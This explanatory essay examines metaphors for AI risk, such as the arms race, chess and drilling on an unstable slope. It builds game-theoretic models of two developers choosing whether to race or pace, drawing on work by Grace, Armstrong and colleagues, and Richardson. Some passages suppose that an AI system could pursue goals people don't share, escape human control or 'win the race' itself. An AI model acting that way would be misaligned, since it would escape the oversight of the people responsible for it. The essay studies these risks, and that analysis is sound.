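# Metaphors for AI risk: what the arms race, chess and other comparisons show and hide, and how to choose among them

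## How a metaphor directs attention

People who write about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often explain them by comparison. They say that companies are in an arms race, that humanity is playing chess against an opponent it cannot beat, or that AI is the new nuclear weapon. These comparisons save time because most readers know something about races and bombs but very little about how AI companies make decisions. Each comparison also directs readers' attention, because it suggests who is involved and what it would mean to lose. Anyone choosing a comparison for a speech or report, or judging one already in use, needs a way to identify these built-in assumptions.

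Suppose two companies are each building increasingly capable AI systems. Either could slow down and spend the time on safety work, but would then probably lose customers to the other. A serious failure at either company could harm both of them, and many people who work for neither.

A newspaper could report the facts in the previous paragraph by writing, "Two companies are racing to build the most powerful AI, and neither can risk easing off." It could also write, "Two companies are drilling into the same unstable slope, and a slide would bury both crews and the village below." Readers of the first sentence will want to know who is ahead, by how much, and what would widen the lead. Readers of the second will hardly think about who has drilled deepest. They will want to know how likely a slide is, whether anyone is measuring the ground, who has the authority to stop the drilling, and whether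 anyone has told the village.

### The parts of a metaphor

A metaphor describes one thing, the target (AI development), in terms of a more familiar thing, the source (a race, a slope). The mapping pairs parts of the source with parts of the target. An entailment is a conclusion that the audience carries over from the source without being told it.

| In the AI situation | As a race | As drilling on a slope |
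|---|---|---|
| The two companies | Runners | Drilling crews |
| More capable systems | Ground covered | Deeper holes |
| One company slows down | It falls behind | The strain on the slope eases |
| A serious failure at one company | That runner falls and the other passes | A slide buries both crews |
| The public | Spectators | The village |

Comparing AI development to a race implies that the public are spectators and that one company's failure is good news for its rival, even if the writer says neither. It also implies a finish line and a winner. Comparing it to crews drilling on a dangerous slope has faults too. That comparison doesn't explain why the crews keep drilling, and it suggests that a competent geologist could measure the danger, which may well be false of AI.

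Strictly, a metaphor implies a comparison, while an analogy points out a similarity to explain or predict something. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI law, uses the terms more or less interchangeably in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (2023) because people seem to process both in similar ways. The difference rarely matters to someone choosing a message, and "metaphor" can cover both.

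### What the audience carries over

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson gave the classic account of how a metaphor directs attention in 1980. Their first example is how English speakers talk about argument. People attack a position, defend a claim, shoot down an objection, and win or lose. Lakoff and Johnson held that these expressions form a coherent set because they all come from comparing argument with war, and that the comparison shapes how people argue as well as how they talk about it. By drawing attention to the combat in an argument, the metaphor hides the cooperation, so someone absorbed in defending a position overlooks the fact that the other person is giving up time to try to reach an understanding.

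The mapping is also always partial, because if every part matched, the two things would be the same. English speakers spend, waste and invest time as if it were money, but nobody can refund a spent hour. "AI development isn't really a race" is therefore a weak objection on its own, since the same could be said of any metaphor. A critic also has to name a part that doesn't match and show that the audience will draw a conclusion from it.

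Lakoff and Johnson's evidence came mainly from examples of ordinary speech. These examples are good evidence that such comparisons pervade the language, but much weaker evidence that changing the wording changes what people decide. Testing that requires experiments like the ones psychologists later ran, describing crime as either a beast or a virus.

The phrase "highlights and hides" also leaves open which parts of the source will carry over. The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed rules for this in *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983). She separated attributes, which belong to one thing (the sun is yellow), from relations, which hold between two or more (the planet revolves around the sun). A relation can also connect other relations, as when the sun's pull *causes* the planet to revolve. On her theory, people interpreting an analogy discard the attributes, try to preserve the relations,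 and prefer relations that belong to a connected system, a preference she called systematicity.

Her examples make the rules plausible. A battery can be compared with a reservoir despite their different sizes and shapes, because both store energy and release it to drive something else. When people compare the atom with the solar system, they carry over the fact that the sun is more massive than the planet but not that it is hotter, though the two statements have the same form. Temperature is tied to nothing else in that system, whereas mass is tied to attraction, distance and motion, so if the planet were heavier, the sun would have to circle it.

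Treating a race this way leaves out the runners' legs, the track and the weather, and keeps a small system of connected relations: one runner is ahead of the other, slowing down causes a runner to fall behind, and being ahead at the end causes that runner to win the prize. In a notation like Gentner's, the middle relation would be CAUSE [SLOWS (A), AHEAD-OF (B, A)]. Because the relations are connected, a speaker who says "race" only to convey speed should expect the audience to think of the prize and the loser as well.

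Some metaphors mainly convey an attribute. "She's a giraffe" means little more than that someone is tall, and calling AI a "black box" mostly means that it is opaque. Such metaphors are fairly safe to use, but they do little to explain who can do what to whom.

Gentner (2025) reports in *Analogy* that researchers now generally agree on structure-mapping as the core process, although they still dispute whether causal analogies need a separate account. She describes entailments as candidate inferences. People notice the structure that source and target share, find something attached to it in the source but missing from the target, and project it across. The resulting inference may be false. People can check whether it is consistent with the rest of the mapping, whether it conflicts with what they already know about the target, and sometimes whether it is relevant to their purpose. The check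 against existing knowledge should worry anyone who writes about AI for the public, because readers who know the industry only through the metaphor cannot make that check. A reader who follows the industry can reject "the loser gets nothing" by pointing to the several companies that sell rival systems side by side.

Writers can also choose a poor metaphor because people tend to recall cases that look like the one at hand, even when a case that looks different but has the same structure would be more useful. Critics called the early experiments on this artificial because participants had to memorise stories supplied by the researchers. Gentner describes a 2015 study by Trench and Minervino that answered this objection by using popular films the participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Participants had to produce a persuasive analogy for a new scenario with the same structure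 as one in a film. When the scenario also resembled the film on the surface, 70 percent used the film; when it did not, 30 percent did. So the first metaphor that occurs to someone writing about AI will probably be one that looks like AI, such as a robot or a brain, whether or not its parts relate to each other as those in the real situation do. Experts in a field are better at recalling cases with the same structure.

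### Setting the problem

A metaphor can also determine what people think the problem is. Schön (2012), in *Generative metaphor*, a chapter first published in 1979, made this argument about social policy, where he thought setting the problem was harder than solving it. His example was slum housing. As the Encyclopedia of World Problems' *Generative metaphor and policy-making* retells it, officials who see a slum as a blight or a disease try to remove it, as a surgeon would, while those who see a natural community look for ways to improve the life already there. Schön quoted an American judge who thought a slum had a congenital disease and concluded that the whole area needed a new plan. The planners who carried out such clearances may have been competent, and their mistake, if they made one, may have been to accept the description of the slum as diseased before they started planning.

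In a passage that the publisher John Benjamins quotes in a bibliography entry, Schön says that people already think about social policy through "pervasive, tacit" metaphors. He was not recommending metaphors, but their existing influence is a reason to bring them into the open. A government that thinks in terms of the race will see its problem as staying ahead, and will see a safety rule as something that slows it down. If the same government thought in terms of the slope, it would ask about monitoring and about who may order a halt. An official trying to stay ahead will find even a very good answer to those questions irrelevant.

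### Same facts or different claims

Framing, in the broad sense, is choosing which considerations a message makes prominent, and a metaphor is one way to do it. Researchers have used the word for two different things. Equivalence framing presents the same information in logically equivalent ways, such as "two-thirds wins" and "one-third loses", an example from Brugman's *Equivalence and emphasis frames*. Emphasis framing makes different considerations prominent. According to Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar, the communicator changes the presentation in equivalence framing and the content in emphasis framing.

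An equivalence pair for AI would be "a one in ten chance of disaster" and "a nine in ten chance of avoiding it" (the figure is only an illustration). The race and the slope are not equivalent in this way, because the public watches the race but gets buried on the slope, and neither description can be converted into the other. Two metaphors could come close to equivalence if their sources shared the same relations, as a foot race and a horse race do. But people argue about metaphors because the relations differ, so most AI metaphors are emphasis frames.

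This affects what we can conclude when a metaphor changes people's answers. If people answer differently when told that two-thirds win than when told that one-third lose, they are being inconsistent, because only the wording has changed. But if they answer differently after the race metaphor than after the slope metaphor, they may be responding sensibly to two different claims. A communicator therefore cannot defend a metaphor as just a way of putting things, because part of what it conveys is a claim about the world, which may be wrong.

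### The metaphors people use for AI

Maas collected 55 analogies for AI from expert, policy and public debate and sorted them into five categories. The table gives one or two from each category, with some of the concerns he associates with them.

| Category | Examples | What they bring to a policymaker's attention |
|---|---|---|
| Essence: what AI is | Black box; brain | Opacity and loss of control; comparisons with human traits |
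| Operation: how it works | "Stochastic parrot", a system that strings words together without understanding them | Bias, mimicry, fundamental limits |
| Relation: how people stand towards it | Tool; animal | Reliability; responsibility for what it does |
| Function: what people use it for | Critical strategic asset, like nuclear weapons | Geopolitics, development races between states, proliferation |
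| Impact: its side effects | Driver of catastrophic risk | Whether AI systems share human values; whether to pause or halt |

The opening example also applies to governments. A minister who thinks of AI as a strategic asset considers development races, while one who thinks of it as a catastrophic risk asks whether to pause development.

The Institute for Law & AI review also sets out five stages at which metaphors can shape a technology and the response to it. They can affect innovation. On one account, calling the electric car a "computer on wheels" helped keep engineers interested after General Motors cancelled its early model, the EV1. They can affect which scholars study a technology's effects, and with what methods. They can help put an issue on the regulatory agenda. During policymaking, they make some remedies look natural. Officials who think of AI as a product, for example, turn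 to product safety law, which can miss risks that arise during development. Finally, they can influence legislatures and courts. In lawsuits over image generators, the plaintiffs called the models collage tools that store compressed copies of artists' work. Some critics replied that a model is more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement, which would suggest fair use or no copyright issue at all.

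In these case histories, it is hard to separate the effect of the words from the interests of the people who used them. The US military described "cyberspace" as a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space, and its role in cybersecurity grew to include a new Cyber Command. But if the military already wanted a larger role, it had good reason to favor the term. Vivid language can also fail. Maas cites the argument that campaigners who emphasized visceral injuries made more progress against blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines than against "killer robots".

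Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked about 1,000 US residents a month between May 2023 and August 2024, with some months missing, to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and give a reason. From 11,790 valid answers they identified 20 dominant metaphors. The most common were a tool and a brain (10 percent each), followed by a search engine (9 percent), then an assistant and a robot (8 percent each). A god accounted for 1 percent and a thief for 0.5 percent, or 57 people. AIhub reported that Cheng told a workshop that AI, unlike trains (the "iron horse") or the internet (the "web"), has no single dominant metaphor, which is consistent with the survey, where no metaphor made up more than about a tenth of the answers.

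Cheng and colleagues used language models to score the answers and found that human-like metaphors became 34 percent more common over the period. Implied warmth rose by 41 percent, while implied competence fell by 8 percent. The metaphors also correlated with attitudes toward AI. Demographics and use of AI tools explained 12 percent of the variation in trust and 10 percent in willingness to adopt AI. Adding the metaphors and their scores raised these figures to 21 and 18 percent. The metaphors may not have caused these attitudes, since people who already trust AI may choose friendlier comparisons.

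No race appears among the 20, but the researchers asked for "the best metaphor for how AI works", which a race doesn't describe. Americans may still think of AI development as a race. The survey also ended in August 2024, a long time ago in this field. The race metaphor is easy to find elsewhere. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, a blogger's overview of mostly 2025 research, reports that media scholars found AI development framed as a war, a race and a dance. The blogger found no academic metaphor analysis devoted to the language of AI safety, including "guardrails" and "alignment", but passes on Jack Stilgoe's response to a headline that warned of a dangerous path without guardrails. He jokingly asked whether we shouldn't take a different path if this one is dangerous, which is a correct inference from the metaphor.

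A companion post, Making Science Public's *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI*, describes a shift between 2024 and 2025 from oracles and wizards to funhouse mirrors and snake oil, and from AI's usefulness to individuals to its effects on society. Some of that shift probably comes from the choice of sources, since the blogger drew the earlier list from public discourse and the later one from papers by academics, whose job includes being critical.

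### When the message is about rivals

The public's favourite metaphors, such as the tool and the search engine, include a user but no competitor. Most of the entries in Maas's collection likewise describe the AI system, and only a few, such as the strategic asset, concern relations among the people building it. Metaphors that leave out these relations are adequate for explaining what a chatbot does, but not for a message about risk among rivals, which needs to convey the strategic structure: who the players are, what options, payoffs and information each has, when they move, and whether they can make binding agreements.

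Much of the danger can come from that structure. A company that would gladly slow down if its competitor did the same may still press on because it expects the competitor to, and no description of the technology will show this. The right advice also depends on the structure. If the first company to finish really would take everything safely, slowing down lets a competitor win. But if a failure at either company would ruin both, a company that cuts safety work to stay ahead adds to its own risk. The race and slope metaphors differ on this point. To judge which is closer to the truth, one first has to describe the situation in plain terms by answering six questions, one for each part of the strategic structure.

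## Describing the strategic situation before choosing a metaphor

The six questions come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Anyone judging a metaphor can answer them in ordinary words before doing any mathematics.

1. Who are the players? A player makes choices that change the result and cares which result occurs. AI companies and governments qualify. The public has a great deal at stake but few moves of its own. The hard case is the AI system itself. If it could come to pursue goals that people don't share, it belongs on the list, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) closes with the possibility that "AI itself wins the race". If it can only malfunction, it is a hazard, like the unstable slope.
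2. What can each player do? Developers can usually do more than race or stop. They can slow down, share safety research, merge, or lobby for a rule that binds everyone. It also matters which decision is under discussion. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats building nuclear weapons and using them as two different games.
3. What does each player gain or lose, and can all of them lose together? In a zero-sum game one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, so the players have nothing to agree about. Two scorpions in a bottle are not in such a game, because both can die.
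4. What does each player know? Developers may be unsure how far a rival has got, what it intends, or how dangerous the technology is. Governments that cannot tell a rival's defensive preparations from offensive ones face a security dilemma.
5. Does the order of moves matter, and does the game end? A race needs a finish. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that countries don't race over GDP, because nobody could ever finish. The only finish they can find for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as able as the best people at all cognitive work, is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Without one, a loser may catch up.
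6. Can the players communicate, check on each other, and bind themselves? Rivals may be able to talk without being able to inspect each other's data centers, and may be able to inspect without having anyone to punish a breach.

### Two developers who race or pace

Suppose two AI developers each choose between racing (developing as fast as possible) and pacing (slowing down so that safety work can keep up). *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from a September 2026 call for "pacing the frontier" by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

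In this example, the players are the two developers, and the AI system is a hazard. Each developer chooses once, at the same time as the other, whether to pace or race, and neither can make a binding commitment. Both know all the payoffs. Leaving catastrophe aside, each gets 6 if both pace and 5 if both race. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. A catastrophe subtracts 20 from each developer's payoff. Its probability is 0 if both pace, *q* if one races, and *p* if both race. These numbers are only illustrative.

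The expected payoffs follow by subtracting the probability of catastrophe times 20. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 6, 6 | 2 − 20*q*, 10 − 20*q* |
| A races | 10 − 20*q*, 2 − 20*q* | 5 − 20*p*, 5 − 20*p* |

In this table, a developer whose rival paces does better by racing if 10 − 20*q* is more than 6, which means *q* is below 0.2. If the rival races, the developer does better by racing too if 5 − 20*p* is more than 2 − 20*q*, which means *p* − *q* is below 0.15. This second comparison depends on how much risk the developer adds by joining a race already under way, not on the total risk.

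These two thresholds divide the possibilities into four games.

| | Joining a racer adds less than 0.15 to the risk | Joining a racer adds more than 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| A lone racer creates a risk below 0.2 | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
| A lone racer creates a risk above 0.2 | Stag hunt | Pacing is best whatever the other does |

With *q* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.2, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma.

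| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| A races | 8, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, since 8 is more than 6 and 1 is more than 0. So both race and get 1, although both could have had 6. A promise to pace won't help, because each would gain by breaking it, by 2 if the other kept it and by 1 if not. An enforced fine of more than 2 for racing would make pacing the better choice whatever the other does. An opinion piece in the Financial Express in September 2026 made this case for regulation, arguing that safety would stop being a competitive disadvantage if the same rules covered every leading developer.

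When *q* is still 0.1 but *p* is 0.4, the game is chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| A races | 8, 0 | −3, −3 |

Only the bottom right cell has changed, but a developer that expects its rival to race now prefers to pace, because 0 is better than −3. The game has two stable outcomes, in which neither developer can do better by changing only its own choice. In each, one developer races and the other paces. Commitment therefore matters, and it can do harm as well as good. A developer that visibly commits itself to racing, say by signing contracts it cannot cancel, forces the other to pace. If both do this, both race and each gets −3. A developer that commits itself to pacing, with nothing in return, lets its rival race and get 8. The useful kind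 of commitment is a joint one that binds each developer only as long as it binds the other.

With *q* = 0.25 and *p* = 0.3, the game is a stag hunt. The name comes from a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together and either can catch a hare alone, but a hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases hares catches nothing.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 6, 6 | −3, 5 |
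| A races | 5, −3 | −1, −1 |

A developer gains nothing by racing against one that paces. Each would still race if it expected the other to race, so mutual pacing and mutual racing are both stable. With these payoffs, a developer does better by pacing if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to pace. The developers therefore need assurance that the other will pace, and fines are not necessary if each can see what the other is doing. Promises alone may not be enough, because even a developer that intended to race would have a reason to promise restraint. It would want its rival to pace, since it would then get 5 instead of −1.

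Finally, with *q* = 0.25 and *p* = 0.6, pacing is best whatever the other does.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 6, 6 | −3, 5 |
| A races | 5, −3 | −7, −7 |

If developers in this position race, either they have misjudged the risk or their real payoffs differ from those in the table. Better information can correct a misjudgment. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) compares building very dangerous AI to eating sand. People everywhere avoid eating sand, without a treaty or inspectors, because they know it is bad for them.

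None of the four games is zero-sum, because in each one both developers prefer mutual pacing to mutual racing. They therefore have a reason to negotiate. A metaphor that presents them as pure opponents hides this shared interest, even when it correctly implies that they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

### What people dispute when they dispute the metaphor

Two officials could agree on everything the companies have done and still disagree about the game. Suppose one thinks *q*, the risk of catastrophe that a lone racer would run, is 15 percent, and the other thinks it is 25 percent. Pacing against a developer that paces yields 6. Racing against that developer yields 7 on the first official's figure and 5 on the second's. The first will say AI is an arms race and the second will say it isn't, and they could argue about the word "race" without finding out that they disagree about *q*.

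*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) points out that people may build AI very fast even when doing so doesn't serve their interests, so the companies' speed doesn't show whether they should be racing. Grace compares this to rival cities hauling wooden horses through their own gates, each hoping to bring in treasure before its enemies do, when nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. Whether any city should race depends on what the horses contain.

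A common complaint is equally ambiguous. Kim, in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*, calls AI a modern arms race in which no one wants to ease up first. That is true in both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. The difference is that if one side did ease up, the rival would do the same in a stag hunt but would take the lead and keep it in a prisoner's dilemma.

Specialists disagree about the game too. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, pairs capability races with the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship with chicken, and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. These pairings are reasonable defaults, but a capability race need not be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that the race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. Abraham, Kavner and Moon,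 of the American policy institute RAND, study the race in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. According to a later paper by the economist David Tan, they found that the dilemma becomes a coordination game, in which mutual restraint is stable, once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

People may also disagree about the 2, the payoff for coming second. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and trace it to four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that it gives its owner a decisive advantage, that national security depends on who gets that advantage, and that someone else is racing or will. If AGI doesn't give a decisive advantage, a country can recover from coming second. Their own reasoning fits a stag hunt. They accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent certain to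 race, but they don't think any opponent is certain to, partly because a country's own racing makes its opponents more likely to race.

### Racing to the Precipice

Developers can choose to be more or less careful, but a table with two rows leaves out that choice. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) built an early model of an AI race around this choice. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, set by chance between 0 and a ceiling *µ*. Each team then picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

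A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Skill matters more relative to risk-taking when the ceiling *µ* is higher, because skimping on safety can raise a score by at most 1, which makes little difference when capabilities are spread over a wide range.

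Suppose every team in the model knows every other team's capability, and the leading team is 0.3 ahead. If the leader took full precautions, the second team could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.7. The leader therefore cuts its safety until the second team no longer thinks the extra risk worth taking, which happens when the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity. At full enmity this is 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. At half that enmity it is 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. The leader isn't reckless in either case, because it cuts safety only as far as it must to keep a hostile team from trying to overtake it.

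Armstrong and colleagues derived formulas for the risk under three states of knowledge. With *µ* set to 2, those formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

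More teams and more enmity usually raise the risk. So does knowing how capable the other teams are, because a team that can see a rival just behind it can tell whether cutting corners would make the difference, which it couldn't do without knowing where it stood. But when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can lower the risk, since only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to come first in a large field. And when enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

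All this depends on assumptions that a reader should check before using the conclusions. In the model, teams choose their safety level once, can't watch each other and respond, and have no agreements. The first AI decides the outcome, and only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster. At full enmity, a team considers a rival's success exactly as bad as a world-ending disaster, so it has no reason to prefer losing the race to causing one.

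*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), models two states that either race or pause. It assumes that a racer who wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of the result, a catastrophe that can be far worse than a rival's complete victory. When the states are evenly matched and the winner takes everything (with the uncertainty setting at 0.1), both race if the catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above that ratio, mutual pausing is stable, and the states are in a stag hunt until the ratio reaches about 8.9. Beyond that, pausing is best even against a rival that races. A government that sees losing control as somewhat worse than losing to its rival will therefore behave quite differently from one that sees it as extinction, even though the technology, the rival and the odds are the same.

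When the states are unevenly matched, Roussel and colleagues find another possible outcome, in which the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Symmetrical metaphors, such as two runners or two drivers, can't represent this outcome.

### Grace's case against the arms race, and the best reply

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI at the research group AI Impacts, objected to the arms race comparison in a 2023 essay for Time. In a classic arms race, two countries spend heavily on weapons and neither gains on the other. Both would have been better off saving the money, but each is right to keep building because it would lose if it stopped alone. Grace's main objection is that one of the parties can in principle win such a race, whereas with AI the winner may be the AI itself, in which case hurrying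 can make a party lose.

In her 2022 essay, Grace assigns numbers to the arms race. A player loses 1 unit by building, and one that builds alone takes 10 from the other. If both build, each ends up 1 unit poorer than if neither had, as in any prisoner's dilemma. She then supposes that if anyone builds, there is a 50 percent chance that both players lose 10. A lone builder now expects to lose 1 unit, so each player should build only if it expects the other to, which makes the game a stag hunt. If we vary only this risk, the game is a prisoner's dilemma below 45 percent and a stag hunt from 45 to 90 percent. Above 90 percent, building is a mistake whatever the other player does. Grace says that her numbers are made up and that the loss from human extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of the research, so these percentages should not be taken literally.

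The *Time* essay lists other facts that could change the game, including how much a slower pace improves safety, how far one party's safety work protects everyone, whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster, and how much the danger grows when more parties speed up. Most of these correspond to a number in the racing-and-pacing table. Grace adds that people caught in a bad game can try to leave it, since they can talk, make commitments, check whether others keep theirs, and ask governments for rules.

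She also asks whose payoffs are in the table. Whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most people, but it matters a lot to the researchers and investors involved, and talk of an arms race supports their belief that they have to keep going. This applies to the tables above, which include only what the two developers stand to lose. She compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person reasons that Bob might sprint, and that he could sprint more carefully than Bob.

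The best reply is that, although the ice is thin, Bob is going to run anyway, so the danger exists whatever anyone else does, and the only open question is who reaches the riches if the ice holds. In 2022, Grace had an imagined friend make a version of this argument. The friend says that even if humanity is unlikely to survive, it matters so much who is in control if it does that even a small chance of the better side being in control is worth racing for.

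Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, formalizes the reply. When a catastrophe would ruin both players alike, whoever causes it, the harm appears on both sides of each player's comparison between deploying now and waiting. It therefore cancels out, and players deploy as if the risk did not exist. Tan also finds that a worse catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which players deploy at an expected loss. If that is right, frightening people with the size of the disaster will not slow a race that has begun.

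Tan's argument amounts to setting *p* equal to *q* in the racing-and-pacing example, so that a second racer adds no danger. If the rival races, racing is then better than pacing, by 5 to 2 before counting the risk, however bad the catastrophe is. The argument is correct for that case, and the same is true in Grace's own 50 percent game, where each player should build if the other will. But it holds only if the two probabilities are equal or very nearly equal. If the loss from a catastrophe were 2,000 instead of 20, a developer would do better to pace as soon as its racing added more than 0.15 percentage points to the risk. A second racer is likely to add at least that much, if only because two racing developers give each other less time.

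The reply also assumes that the rival is racing. Tan acknowledges this and contrasts the paper with the RAND report, which covers the period before a race begins, when players can still choose whether to have one. With *p* and *q* both at 0.5 in the example, mutual pacing yields a payoff of 6 and racing alone yields 0, so nobody would start a race against a rival known to be pacing. Tan also assumes that second place is worth almost nothing, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt. Tan's proposed remedies, making developers liable for the harm they cause and sharing the winner's prize, would change the payoffs.

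The last consideration in Grace's favor applies even when the rival is certain to race. In one of her models, a developer faces an opponent that puts everything into speed, misaligned AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and the developer is certain to lose the race if it commits fully to safety. It should still put everything into safety, because half of its safety work carries over to the opponent, and that is worth more than the chance of coming first. Grace doubts that her models are very good, but they do show that "they will build it anyway" is not enough to justify racing. A developer also has to know whether the rival would use the developer's safety research, and describing the situation as a race gives nobody a reason to ask that.

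### What two-player tables leave out

Developers choose between racing and pacing with every new system, not just once as the tables assume, and a developer that expects to meet its rival again has more to lose by cheating. Suppose the two developers in the prisoner's dilemma above agree to pace, but if either one races, both will race in every later round. Cheating raises the cheater's payoff by 2 in the first round and lowers it by 5 in every later one. If the chance of another round is above 2 in 7, or about 29 percent, the agreement holds without any enforcement (leaving aside that a catastrophe might end the series). It fails if the next round is likely to be the last, so someone who believes in a finish line has reason to think restraint will break down close to it.

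Fudenberg and Koh study a more realistic version, in which two firms continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm's capabilities are ahead of safety research, and it becomes more likely as that gap grows. Of racing and pacing, only racing is an equilibrium when the hazard is low, and only pacing is when the hazard is high. At hazards in between, the same firms could settle into either. Faster progress in safety research favors pacing, but a race remains possible even when safety research nearly keeps up with the fastest possible development.

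They also find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. A firm that can conceal its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes cheating more attractive. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found ignorance safest, because teams in their earlier model choose only once, so knowledge of a close rival can only tempt them to cut corners. When firms can respond to each other, the same knowledge lets them catch a cheat. Since real developers respond to each other, the later result is the better guide to policy on transparency, at least where firms are trying to keep to a slower pace.

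Repeating a game can create a dilemma that a single round doesn't have. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both take the unsafe option in a round get 2 each, while two who both play safe get 1 each, so neither has reason to regret the unsafe choice. But unsafe choices build up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe expect 59 each, and two who are never safe expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding ruin. Once that risk passes about 13 percent, both would have done better by always playing safe, even though the unsafe option looked better in every round. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, likewise finds that adding cumulative risks to the game could create conditions for cooperation.

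Assurance is harder to get with more players. In the stag hunt above, a developer should pace if it is more than two-thirds confident that its rival will. Suppose it has five rivals, any one of which could spoil the arrangement by racing, and it is 90 percent confident in each. If their choices are independent, its confidence in all five is only 59 percent, so it should race. The people within each government or company are also playing games of their own. Roussel and colleagues give the example of an American administration, which faces an election every four years and may favor policies that produce results before the vote.

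The tables also assume that both players believe the same *p* and *q*. Suppose that developer A believes the stag hunt figures and developer B believes those of the prisoner's dilemma. B will race whatever A does. A would prefer to pace if B did too, but if it knows what B believes, it will also race. An observer might well conclude that both companies wanted to race. Inspections and pledges from A would not stop B, because B isn't racing out of fear that A will. A rule that both must follow could change the result, as could evidence that persuades B that a lone racer is in more danger than B thinks.

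## The arms race and the race to a finish line

"AI race" can mean two things. In an arms race, two hostile countries each build more weapons because the other does, and neither expects the race to end. In a race to a finish line, such as the American and Soviet race to the Moon, whoever arrives first wins a prize. People who talk about an "AI arms race" often combine the two and describe a hostile military power that could win. This gives an audience a stronger reason to hurry than either comparison alone, because the loser would have to live with an armed winner.

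The two metaphors also imply different behavior by a country that falls behind. In an arms race it has a reason to build more, because its rival now looks more dangerous, whereas a runner who is hopelessly behind in a race for a single prize may as well give up.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician and Quaker who had driven an ambulance in the First World War, described an arms race with two equations. Let *x* and *y* be the two countries' stocks of arms. Each year,

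change in *x* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

change in *y* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The numbers *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, and *a* and *b* measure how much the expense of its own arms holds it back. *g* and *h* represent grievances that would lead a country to arm even if its rival had nothing. The build-up levels off if *ab* is greater than *kl*, and grows without limit if *kl* is greater.

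Suppose both countries start with no arms and have grievances of 10. The table gives each country's stock of arms in two cases, which are identical except that the reaction and expense numbers are swapped.

| Year | Stable: reaction 0.2, expense 0.4 | Runaway: reaction 0.4, expense 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 34 | 74 |
| 10 | 45 | 260 |
| 20 | 49 | 1,867 |

The stable pair never goes above 50. In the first year nobody could tell the two pairs apart, so a visible build-up doesn't show that a runaway race has started.

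Higher grievances raise the level at which the stable pair's arms settle, while a stronger reaction can stop them from settling at all. If grievances rise from 10 to 15, each country's arms level off at 75 instead of 50. With grievances still at 10, raising reaction from 0.2 to 0.3 makes them level off at 100, and at 0.4 they never level off. If the runaway pair had goodwill (negative grievance) of 10 instead, both countries would disarm completely from any equal starting point below 50 and race from any above it.

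Richardson's equations include no end to the race and no prize. The countries in them don't make choices, unlike the developers in the payoff tables. Richardson said that he was describing what people would do if they did not stop to think.

### Both races and the six questions

| | Arms race | Race to a finish line | AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | Hostile states | Runners | Companies, governments, perhaps AI systems |
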